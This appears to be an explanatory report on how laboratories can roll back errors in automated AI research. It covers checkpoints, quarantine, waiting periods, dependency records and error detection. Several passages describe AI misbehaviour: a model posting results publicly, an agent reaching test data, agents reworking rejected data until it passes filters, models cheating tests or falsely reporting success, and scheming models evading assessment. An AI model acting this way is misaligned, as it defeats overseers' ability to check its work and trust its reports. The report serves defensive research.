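Pre-training for the largest K2-Horizon model, the long first stage in which it learned to predict text, took 450,000 steps of about 33.6 million tokens each. The deepest rollback, 4,217 steps, discarded about 141 billion tokens, or a little under 1% of pre-training. The table includes rough prices, based on about $8 per step. This estimate assumes six arithmetic operations per token for each of the 23 billion parameters in use at a time, chips running at 40% of their peak speed, and a price of $2.50 per hour for each chip.

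| When the fault enters and when someone finds it | Steps lost | Share of pre-training | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found 1,000 steps later, checkpoints every 250 steps | 1,125 | 0.25% | $9,000 |
| Found 30,000 steps later, checkpoints every 5,000 steps | 32,500 | 7% | $260,000 |
| Enters around step 100,000, found at the end | 352,500 | 78% | $2.9 million |
| Present from the start, found at the end | 450,000 | 100% | $3.7 million |

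If this pre-training took 90 days, it would complete 5,000 steps a day, so the earlier example, in which the researcher found the leak after six days, would fall in the second row. The leading laboratories' largest runs probably cost far more, but the shares would be the same.

If a fault is equally likely to enter at any step and nobody finds it until the end, it wastes half the run on average, and developers also have to repeat every later stage. An error that enters during finetuning takes much less work to undo because the pre-trained weights are still sound, which makes Bowman's proposal to rewind finetuning practical. Developers may prefer to accept a late fault in pre-training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a case in which the team found duplicates in its prepared data and continued training.

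Storage limits how far back a laboratory can roll a model. One full checkpoint of a 375-billion-parameter model takes about 4.5 terabytes if the weights and the optimiser's two running averages use four bytes per number. Keeping all 1,800 checkpoints from pre-training would take about 8 petabytes, while keeping one for every 5,000 steps would take about 0.4 petabytes. One precaution that takes little storage is to add the least trusted data last and permanently keep a checkpoint from just before it was added.

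### Retraining only the affected part

Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each one. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves its weights before every new slice. The models classify an input by voting. If an example later has to be removed, the developer need only retrain the one model that saw it, starting from the checkpoint saved before that example's slice.

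With 20 shards, removing one example means repeating at most a twentieth of the training. The savings shrink when several examples must be removed, because they usually fall in different shards. Eight random examples fall in between six and seven shards on average, and 18 fall in about twelve. In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues with 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing eight examples from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and removing 18 from a set of house-number images was 2.45 times as fast. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other data greatly reduced that loss.

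Sharded training may work better for removing research errors than for handling scattered privacy requests. If a laboratory gives each agent's data its own shard and one agent wrote all the bad examples, the laboratory has to retrain only one model.

But SISA is a poor fit for large language models. It trains each model on a small part of the data, while language models gain much of their ability from seeing a great deal of varied text. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) also notes that SISA was designed for classification and that a majority vote does not work for generating data, so it pools samples from every model instead. Pooling can produce a dataset, but it doesn't turn 20 models' separate answers to a question into one good answer. A developer could average the models' predictions for each next word, but would have to run all 20 models for every word.

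Keeping doubtful data separate is still useful. A developer can finetune a copy of the model on it and leave the main model unchanged. If the data turns out to be bad, the developer deletes the copy.

### A model in quarantine

Quarantine means keeping a model or dataset from being used or copied elsewhere until somebody has checked it. For a new model, the laboratory has to decide who may run it, what it may write to, where its output may go and what ends the restrictions.

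annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a specific rule. Before testing begins, the developer sends an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For a set number of days, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The hash matters because even a small amount of further training produces different weights, and it lets the auditor confirm that the model in use is the one that passed.

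The rule lets the developer keep training the same weights during the wait. Otherwise, annawang argues, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. As an emergency exception, the auditor can release one named checkpoint solely to try to stop a harmful model that is already causing damage.

Only the testers and their tools should be able to start a quarantined model. The model can write to a temporary disk, but not to the shared code, the agents' notes or the store of checkpoints. Its answers may go into test reports, and every file it produces should be labelled with the model's fingerprint. No other model should train on those files. Otherwise, a laboratory could delete the model after a failed test, but its influence could persist in a successor trained on its output.

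The quarantine should end only when the model has passed tests chosen in advance, the minimum time is over and a named person has approved the release. The tests keep an unexamined model from being released just because the time has run out, and the minimum time gives people less reason to rush the tests. If the model fails, the developers return to earlier weights, change the training and begin a new quarantine with a new hash.

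OpenAI's experience with the model that posted its results publicly shows why one round of tests may not be enough. The tests had missed its unwanted behaviour, which staff noticed during limited internal use. After pausing access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session. When it repeated a small set of the old tasks with the new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor and restored limited access. This suggests releasing a model in stages, starting with a few closely watched users, because some problems appear only in real work.

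### Data that pass a check and still do harm

Three lines of research count against releasing a quarantined model's output before the model itself, even if a filter has found nothing wrong with the output.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model finetuned on those lists sometimes became fond of cats too, although no list mentioned them. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in an open model with seven billion parameters.

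Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a finetuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its finetuning service works, so the experiments on its models cannot easily settle whether the effect depends on LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. That condition may often hold inside a laboratory, where one version of a model can easily end up writing training data for another.

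Safety filters can also fail when an agent keeps revising rejected training data until it passes. The final version may still contain the original fault in a form that the filter doesn't detect, even if the agent never meant to deceive anyone. Limiting resubmissions would reduce that risk, as would not telling agents exactly why their data was rejected.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, in which data that is harmless alone can become harmful when mixed with other data. The researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned the name Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German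 to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on twenty times as many of the original lists, with no ordinary ones, led to German answers at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the first 5,000 examples, the number task and the name always occur together, so either could be the cue for German, and the student mostly learns to associate German with the task. The test questions are about other things, so the trait doesn't appear. The ordinary lists show that the task alone doesn't call for German, so the student learns to associate German with the name instead.

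The same pattern appeared with data that rewarded cheating on tests. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under instructions like those in the cheating examples, but left it about the same under a normal instruction. The language models in these experiments had only four or eight billion parameters, and the effect appeared only when the bad examples had a marker that the clean ones lacked. It was also strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the bad ones, so a random mixture of research data may not produce it. However, one agent's data could easily have an accidental marker, such as a standard opening line.

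LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, because Clarke and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained all the weights of a small image classifier.

These results favour testing both the data and a model trained on them. The test model has to be trained on the actual mixture, because approving each dataset separately would miss what Clarke and colleagues found. Ten datasets can be combined in 1,023 ways, but the laboratory needs to test only the combinations it intends to use. Even then, testers who never mentioned Michael would have seen nothing wrong. Testers should therefore compare each dataset with the rest of the mixture and include any distinguishing features in their questions. If the model that wrote the data later fails its own tests, the safest response is to discard the data, even if they look clean.

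### Waiting periods for a whole laboratory

A new model could affect all later research if agents throughout the laboratory began using it the day it finished training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period as one way to keep AI from improving itself too quickly. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait considerably longer.

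Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, is trying out a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. In the meantime, it moved staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That suggests extra time can be useful if people spend it looking for problems.

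*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a much longer lag as one option, with companies using a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress and also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

Both plans are partial quarantines. Amodei's restricts one kind of use of the new model but allows others, including safety research. annawang's rule is stricter and allows only safety testing.

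A longer wait gives testing more time to expose hidden faults. Suppose a fault takes 30 days of testing to surface on average, with the same chance of surfacing each day. The chance that it surfaces within w days is then 1 − e^(−w/30), which is 37% for 14 days, 86% for 60 and 95% for 90. The 30-day average is invented for illustration. Some faults appear only when many agents work together for weeks, or never appear in tests at all, and for those, more varied testing would help more than a longer wait.

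A waiting period also requires enforcement. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that outsiders cannot verify one without audited records of how a company uses its computers, because staff could run the new model on unmonitored machines. Delaying only the public release would not be enough, because a research programme can use a new model long before customers can. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless development and internal use are delayed too.

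### Lost time and competition

The main objection is that waiting slows research and may let a less careful competitor get ahead. How much time a laboratory loses depends on how much better the new model is. If it makes research s times as fast as the old one, w days with the old model achieve as much as w/s days with the new one, so the laboratory loses

w(1 − 1/s)

days. When s is 1.2, a 14-day wait loses about two days and a 90-day wait loses 15. When s is 2, they lose seven and 45. Waiting is therefore most expensive after a large jump in ability, which is also when the developers know least about the model.

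Delays add up if every new model has to wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay stayed this small because research continued with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the project's own modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain these figures are.

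Critics use such numbers to argue that the proposal is too weak. Lifland wants a longer wait, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. But if the delay is that short, the objection that waiting is too burdensome is also weaker.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a lead of a few months in research. A country can keep that advantage while its laboratories wait. Parrack notes that the argument could fail, for example if export controls on chips broke down. The advantage also doesn't protect a single American company that waits while its domestic rivals keep going, which is a good reason to prefer a common rule.

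A laboratory that acts alone can still quarantine the uses that would be hardest to undo. For example, it could let a new model answer questions and test code after two weeks, but keep it from writing training data or changing the training system for three months.

### Weights that have left the laboratory

All of this assumes that the laboratory controls every copy of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from all its users at once. If it has published the weights, as the K2-Horizon team did, anyone may have saved them. The developer can return to an old checkpoint, remove the fault and release a better version, but someone who prefers the faulty model can keep running it and training other models on its output. Open release therefore calls for a very large H, the harm from publishing a serious error, in the earlier rule for deciding how long to hold back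 a paper, and the weights should go through the longest quarantine the laboratory has.

Theft has the same result without anyone's approval, and it can happen during quarantine. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that even storing a powerful model's weights may pose an unacceptable risk for this reason. Slow connections can give people time to react. At two bytes per number, the weights of a 375-billion-parameter model take up about 750 gigabytes. If the machines that hold them can send out only one megabyte a second, copying them takes nearly nine days, or about two if the thief first compresses them to half a byte per number. The two-day copy could start and finish between reviews held every six days, so an automatic alarm has to monitor the traffic.

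A laboratory needs to keep backups of old checkpoints in separate places so that one accident cannot destroy them all, but each extra copy increases the risk of theft. The laboratory can reduce this risk by encrypting the backups and keeping the keys on a different system that neither the agents nor the storage administrators can access.

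## Finding everything that depended on a bad result

Deleting a faulty model, or restoring one agent's files, removes an error only where it began. In the example of the leaked test answers, the researcher can restore Monday's copy of the data-loading script. But another agent may have tuned its method against the inflated scores on Wednesday, and restoring the script doesn't change that agent's files, notes or checkpoints.

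### How one rollback forces another

Sending each affected agent back to its own latest checkpoint from before the problem can go badly wrong if the agents save at different times. If one agent goes back to before it sent a message, the recipient also has to go back to before it received that message.

For example, three research agents might all start at 08:00. Each saves a checkpoint every three hours and sends a result to another agent half an hour later.

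| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves 09:00, sends to C 09:30 | Saves 10:00, sends to A 10:30 | Saves 11:00, sends to B 11:30 |
| 2 | Saves 12:00, sends to C 12:30 | Saves 13:00, sends to A 13:30 | Saves 14:00, sends to B 14:30 |
| 3 | Saves 15:00, sends to C 15:30 | Saves 16:00, sends to A 16:30 | Saves 17:00, sends to B 17:30 |

At 18:00 someone discovers that C made a mistake at 17:10, so C returns to its 17:00 checkpoint. That cancels the result C sent to B at 17:30, so B has to return to 16:00. B's return cancels the result it sent to A at 16:30, so A has to return to 15:00. That cancels the result A sent to C at 15:30, which C's 17:00 checkpoint already contains, so C has to go back again, to 14:00. The same sequence repeats twice more, until A is at 09:00, B is at 10:00 and C is back at the start. The three agents lose 27 of their 30 hours of work because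 of a mistake made 50 minutes before it was discovered.

In their 2002 survey, Elnozahy and colleagues call this the domino effect. They call the latest set of checkpoints that are consistent with each other the recovery line. The agents in the example saved nine checkpoints after the start, and seven were useless.

Coordinated checkpoints prevent the domino effect. If all three agents save together at 17:00, no agent's copy contains a result that the sender's copy has no record of sending. All three can return to 17:00 and lose three hours of work in total. In the simplest method that Elnozahy and colleagues describe, a coordinator signals every process to stop, deal with messages already on their way and save a provisional copy. Once all have confirmed, the coordinator makes the copies permanent and work resumes.

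The main drawback is waiting, since every process stops until the slowest has finished saving. Some methods avoid the pause by having each process send a marker ahead of its first message after a save, so that the recipient saves its own state before reading the message. Others involve only the processes that have exchanged messages, directly or indirectly, since the last checkpoint. Limiting the checkpoint in this way would help little in a programme where every agent reads the same forum.

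The newest joint copy is enough to recover from a crash, so the system can delete the older ones. But a laboratory that has to recover from silent errors needs to keep several weeks of joint copies.

Even then, returning everyone to 17:00 discards more work than necessary. A computer process has to discard a message if its sender is rolled back, because the sender may never produce the same message again. But the output of a finished experiment can stay in an archive even if its author is rolled back. B sent its 16:30 result before C's mistake, so A can keep it. Only C's last hour and B's last half hour are in doubt. The laboratory can know this only if it has a record of who used which results.

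### What a dependency record contains

A dependency record is a log of which results, datasets and models were used to make which others. Shah and Kathrotia propose a suitable format. Each time information moves into or out of an agent's context, memory or files, the software around the model writes an entry. The software does this because a model may misreport what it read. Each entry contains the time, who or what acted, identifiers and hashes of everything that went in and came out, and the results of any checks. It includes a hash of the previous entry, which exposes later tampering.

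An entry for an experiment should also list the settings, the versions of the code and data, and any earlier result used as a baseline. People often forget the baseline because no file passes from one experiment to the other.

Software tools routinely do parts of this. Build tools such as Make and Bazel track which source files go into each program and rebuild only what a change affects. DVC does the same for data processing. Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases store the settings, scores and files of each run. These tools handle files well, but they don't record when an agent reads a score on a forum and changes its plan because of it.

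Two recent systems cover more of the research itself. In *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a research agent keeps its work as a graph that runs from a problem through hypotheses, experiments and findings to claims. When an inspector finds a weak point, the system repairs it and regenerates everything that depends on it. If the repair leaves more weak points than before, or breaks a sound chain of evidence, the system returns to an earlier version of the graph. With this method, 37.85% of claims were supported, compared with 27% for the best competing system. This is a clear improvement, but most claims are still unsupported.

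*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026; not Karpathy's project) describes a ledger that also records decisions and the sentences of a manuscript. In a test on 13 real corrections from the history of scientific software, the ledger always flagged the manuscript reference that relied on the old output. But the developers had entered the links themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how well agents would record them. The ledger also cannot link one claim to another, which is a serious gap for research where later claims rely on earlier ones.

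Some practitioners object that such graphs take too much work to maintain and that a plain log is more practical. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) replies that this ignores the effort of checking later, since outside evaluators of one automated research system needed about as much expert effort to find its failures as original research would have taken. Processing a correction also takes little computing time. On a laptop, Kumar and colleagues did it in about two seconds for an archive of 30,000 records and 65 seconds for one of 300,000.

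Few agents have anything like this yet. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. It describes rollback as the rarest capability, because only 27 of the works include any form of it. That count combines three different things: restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

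The survey's explanation is that agents rarely record which stored facts led to which actions. Ding and colleagues call the missing property rollback traceability. If a stored fact later turns out to be false, an agent without this property can't narrow down which decisions to revisit. The survey covers only selected literature, and commercial laboratories may have unpublished systems. Still, 27 out of 435 is low enough that a laboratory shouldn't assume its agent software has rollback traceability.

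### Working out what is affected

The basic calculation marks the bad result, then everything that used it, then everything that used those, and continues until nothing new turns up.

Finding everything that depended on a bad result requires starting from the step that caused it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems on which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

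Marking everything downstream also marks too much, because a conclusion may have other support. Kumar and colleagues therefore store sets of evidence for each claim. A claim survives if

(every item in at least one of its sets is still valid) and (every item it needs in all cases is still valid).

If experiments 1 and 2 together support a claim, and experiment 3 supports it alone, the claim is still supported when experiment 1 turns out to be bad. It should be withdrawn only if experiment 3 is bad too. In tests on artificial research histories, withdrawing every claim downstream of a bad result wrongly removed 30.3% of the sound claims that had a second line of support. Treating each piece of evidence as sufficient alone was much worse, and caught only 20.5% of the claims that should have been withdrawn.

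*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the downstream work actually goes wrong. Its agents stored facts, some of them false, and drew chains of yes-or-no conclusions from them. After a correction, only about a quarter of the downstream conclusions were wrong. The researchers then had a language model record just the facts that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, these records covered only half of the downstream conclusions but at least 95% of the wrong ones. Using them cut the number of conclusions the agents had to redo by about 44%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

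The savings came from redundancy. When a rule requires any two of four conditions and three hold, one of those three can fail without changing the answer. On a second set of tasks, where each step looked up the answer to the previous one, a correction changed nearly every later conclusion. A research programme probably contains both kinds of dependence. A finding supported by five experiments can survive the loss of one, but a model trained on a faulty dataset has no other support.

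#### Missing links

A record can safely omit only the links that don't matter. When Chae and colleagues replaced the language model's links with the same number of randomly chosen ones, following the record uncovered only about two thirds of the wrong conclusions. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, losing a random 5% of links left 17.2% of the invalid manuscript statements in place.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper effect in agents' memories. Losing 1% of links left 17.7% of the affected items in use, and losing 5% left 61.8%. A single chain of about 19 links would give almost the same figures, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ is 62%. One missing link near the start of a chain hides everything after it, so the first few uses of a new result are the most important to record.

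### How fast a false result spreads

A simple model shows why the delay before a review matters so much. It is an unpublished illustration. Suppose a programme has N results, of which A depend on a false one (counting the false one itself), and each new result relies on m earlier ones chosen at random. While A/N is small, the chance that a new result is affected is about mA/N. Therefore

dA/dN = mA/N, which gives A = A₀(N/N₀)ᵐ.

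With m = 3, the number of affected results grows eightfold each time the archive doubles. The formula double-counts new results that draw on more than one affected result, and the third column accounts for this.

| Results in the archive | Affected, by the formula | Affected, allowing for overlap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 4,000 | 64 | 63 | 1.6% |
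| 8,000 | 512 | 470 | 6% |
| 16,000 | 4,096 | 3,000 | 19% |
| 32,000 | 32,768 | 13,700 | 43% |

These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. By the time the archive reaches 2,000, there is a one in eight chance that nothing has used the false result and about a one in ten chance that more than 17 results are affected.

How far an error spreads depends on how much the archive grows between reviews, and agents make it grow quickly. Karpathy's single agent ran 350 experiments a day. If a programme with 1,000 results grew at that rate, an error that entered just after a review would affect two or three results by the next day, about 40 after a week, and about 1,300 after 30 days. A group of people producing one result a day would need almost three years to double the same archive.

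The earlier formulas for the best review interval assumed that an error does the same damage each day it goes undetected. Here it does more damage each day than the day before, which favours shorter intervals, especially in a young programme. In an archive of 100,000 results, a week of work at the same speed would hardly spread the error. But agents mostly build on recent work, so N should count only the results they still consult, which may be a small part of the archive.

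The weakest assumption is that agents choose earlier results at random. Agents prefer results that look good, and leaked test answers make results look good. If agents chose affected results twice as often as others, the exponent would double to 6, and one false result in an archive of 1,000 would grow to 64 affected results by the time the archive reached 2,000. But not every use of an affected result passes the error on. If only half do, the exponent is 1.5, and only eight of the 4,000 results are actually wrong.

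### Undoing selectively or returning to one date

After the week in this example, returning the whole programme to the last review would discard about 2,450 results to remove 40 affected ones. Selective rollback is clearly better if the record is complete. If the rollback misses 17% of the affected results, as in the test with 5% of links lost, seven stay in use. By the following week, the archive has grown from 3,450 to 5,900 results, and the number of affected results still in use has grown from seven to about 35, almost as many as the original 40.

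A full return to one date doesn't depend on the links, so it also removes the results that nobody knew were affected. It is the safer choice when

- the record has gaps, or agents could have altered it;
- the fault lies in something that nearly all the work used, such as the scoring program;
- a large share of recent work is affected anyway;
- nobody can say exactly what went wrong, only when.

A laboratory can also combine the two approaches. Zhao and colleagues' MemoRepair system first withdraws everything downstream of the error from use by agents. It then rebuilds items in order, restoring each one only after it passes a check and everything it depends on has been restored. Skipping the first step halved the repair time but left every affected item in use during the repair. Rebuilding only the items judged worth it recovered over 91% of what trying to rebuild everything did, using 57%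 to 76% of the resources. Trying to rebuild everything restored fewer than half of the items, often because the others depended on something that was gone.

For research, that suggests returning to a clean joint checkpoint and keeping the discarded week's work as an archive. Reviewers can readmit results from it when the record shows that their inputs were sound, starting with the results that were most expensive to produce. A bad result can still get back in if the record is missing a dependency, but someone will at least have looked at each result before readmitting it.

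### What no record captures

Two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake independently, and the record will not link the two mistakes. It also can't show whether a researcher who opened a report was convinced by it that a method works. She may go on believing this after the report is corrected, much as scientists go on citing retracted papers.

Researchers have measured this problem in AI agents. When Chae and colleagues corrected a false fact in an agent's memory but left a conclusion the agent had drawn from it, the agent answered 90.7% of related questions correctly. Removing the conclusion as well raised this to 99.6%. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but not its source did worse than an empty one, because the agent had nothing left from which it could detect the mistake.

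People can't delete a conclusion in this way. After months of work with leaked test answers, a team may think that 85% is a normal score on its benchmark. When someone fixes the leak and a method scores 70% without the answers, the team may suspect a bug and spend a week looking for it. The laboratory can send a correction to everyone who opened the affected reports and ask them which plans they made because of it. Written reasons for each decision make that question much easier to answer. In the ledger that Kumar and colleagues built, a decision that cites withdrawn evidence is not valid until someone revises it.

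Abandoned directions are harder to recover, because a false negative stops the work that could have shown it was wrong. EviGraph, for example, runs a small pilot experiment for each group of hypotheses and fully tests only the best-supported group. If the pilots wrongly rule out one promising direction in five, the full tests won't reveal the error, because they never include those directions.

The record can help if agents log every rejection along with the scores they compared. When a reviewer finds that the leak inflated one of those scores, they can search the log for every method that was rejected after being compared with it. This doesn't help with a rejection that was wrong for a reason nobody has discovered, such as a bug in the pilot. To catch those, reviewers can retest a random sample of abandoned directions more thoroughly. If one rejection in ten was wrong and the new tests are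 reliable, ten retests have a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake, and twenty have an 88% chance.

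## Noticing errors when people look rarely

Retesting abandoned directions can reveal errors that nobody suspects. The other steps of a rollback, from choosing a checkpoint to tracing dependent results, begin only after someone notices a problem.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint of every action. Separate AI audit agents can read the checkpoints, code and logs, repeat analyses and answer a scientist's questions. They found that in one case the system had gained access to the test data while developing a model. The researchers located the round of work responsible, restored an earlier checkpoint, tightened the sandbox and ran the affected research again. This case resembles the example of the leaked test answers, and the checkpoint helped only because something other than the score revealed the problem.

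### What can reveal an error

How long an error lasts depends largely on what it takes to reveal it.

| What reveals the error | Example | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| A crash or a failed test | A script that no longer runs | Seconds to hours |
| A falling metric | A training run whose loss jumps | Minutes to a day |
| Someone who examines the work | Leaked test answers, which raise the scores | Until the next review, or a later one |
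| Nothing the laboratory has | A sound method that every agent wrongly dismissed | No limit |

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives rare figures on how long errors went unnoticed in a real system, a personal assistant built out of AI agents with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that raised no alarm and lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, which reported no problem during most of the failures. The owner discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output and thinking it looked wrong. Wu left out failures that the tests caught, so this figure is weak evidence of how good the tests were, but it does show that most of the failures they missed were found by a person reading the output.

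In the longest case, a backup to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system was blocking it. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal. A laboratory with this fault could notice an error, decide to roll back and then discover that it had no copies from the past two months.

Language models can also make an error harder to notice by treating it as real information. In another of Wu's cases, a model received error messages in place of news items and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the software company Hugging Face. A research agent could likewise offer a plausible explanation for a strange result when a person would have suspected a bug.

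### Checks that can run between reviews

Some checks need no judgement and can run every night, like the comparison of settings that would have exposed the linter's changes. A program can also confirm that nobody has altered the scoring program, search the training data for test questions, and train the same simple baseline on the current data. If test answers leak into the data, the baseline's score rises, so an alarm on scores needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

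Another useful check is to recompute every reported number. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had writing agents attach to each number a few lines of code that calculate it from the raw data. They planted 138 errors across 24 drafts to test when this check works. When their main writing agent could choose whether to run the check, as many errors remained as with no check. When the check ran automatically after each edit, none remained. Refusing the faulty edit worked no better than telling the agent about the error.

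In the same study, when a paper contained five wrong numbers, AI reviewers quoted them in more than nine out of ten reviews but lowered the overall score by at most about three points out of 100. This is a reason not to base an alarm on the overall score, since a stop rule triggered by a low score would have missed errors that the reviewers had already written down.

Recomputing a number can't show whether it supports the sentence around it. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people checked 618 numbers in five finished AI-written papers and found one mistake. Most of the remaining errors were claims that went beyond the evidence. For example, one paper drew a conclusion about linear classifiers in general after testing only one kind.

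To catch errors in method, a checker needs the records of the work as well as the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing on a balanced test set. With the records, accuracy rose to 81.5%. Queen and colleagues report a larger gain from their audit agents. People who could use the agents reported planted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and the code. Part of that gain probably came from the extra records.

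AI checkers miss some of the same errors as the agents they check. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), automated verifiers with access to the logs caught nearly all planted execution failures but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. Agents that reviewed student projects reliably found technical problems but missed problems of interpretation.

Most checks also target mistakes someone has already made. Wu reviewed 15 of the failures and concluded that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would stop 13 from recurring.

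### When an alarm should stop the agents

After an alarm, the agents can keep working while a person on call investigates, or they can stop. Let p be the chance that the alarm is genuine. Each day of stopping costs a day's work. Each day of continuing costs p(1 + qH) on average, where qH is again the lasting damage that an undetected error does per day, measured in days' work. Stopping is better when

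p(1 + qH) > 1.

If all the agents' work is reversible, qH is zero, and they may as well continue until someone confirms the error. If qH is 10, they should stop once p exceeds about 9%, and if it is 100, once p exceeds 1%. This is an unpublished illustration, and it ignores that errors spread through later results, which is a reason to stop sooner.

For a weak alarm, the best automatic response is often to close the outbox and leave the agents running, which brings qH close to zero with little disruption. A few events justify an immediate stop whatever the formula gives, such as a change to the scoring program, an attempt to delete checkpoints, or heavy outbound traffic from the machines that hold model weights. In every case someone has to respond within hours, because leaving an alarm until Monday's review hardly shortens the delay.

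### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

These checks work when somebody can specify in advance what a correct result looks like. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that much of alignment research doesn't meet this condition. They think automating this research could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model that it believes is safe, even if no agent sabotages anything.

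The argument starts from the purpose of the research, which is to help a laboratory estimate, before it deploys a new model, the probability that the model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Making this estimate involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. For example, researchers can't safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm to see what it does. They have to test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial scenario, and then judge how much the result reveals about its behavior in real use.

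Developers train agents partly on human approval, so training removes the mistakes that reviewers recognise and leaves the ones they don't. Where people judge badly, an agent can win approval with work that only looks right. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Reviewing more often does little to help with either kind of error.

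The results are also correlated, because the agents share weights and training data, and often methods and assumptions. Suppose ten papers each have a 50% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 1 in 1,024. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and they all clear the model if the assumption is false. Then the chance is at least 10%. Even if the uncertainty given in each paper is correct, a combined estimate that treats the errors as independent would be too low by a factor of at least 100.

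In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks a safe way to learn from failure, because the first clear sign of an overoptimistic assessment may be a misaligned model already in use. This is the most serious part of their argument for a laboratory that relies on rollback, because the laboratory could have every checkpoint and a complete dependency record and still learn of the error only after it has had an irreversible effect.

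The argument is conceptual. Correlation between copies of one model is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how strongly training selects for errors that people miss. That depends on how much of the training uses human approval instead of measurable results. The evidence that Bowkis and colleagues cite comes from errors that were fairly easy to catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The researchers could measure these rates because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't show how often agents mislead people who lack such knowledge.

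### Research that has a score

One reply is to automate the parts of alignment research that benchmarks can measure, as Anthropic did in two experiments with automated alignment researchers. In the first, from April 2026, nine agents far outscored two people on weak-to-strong supervision.

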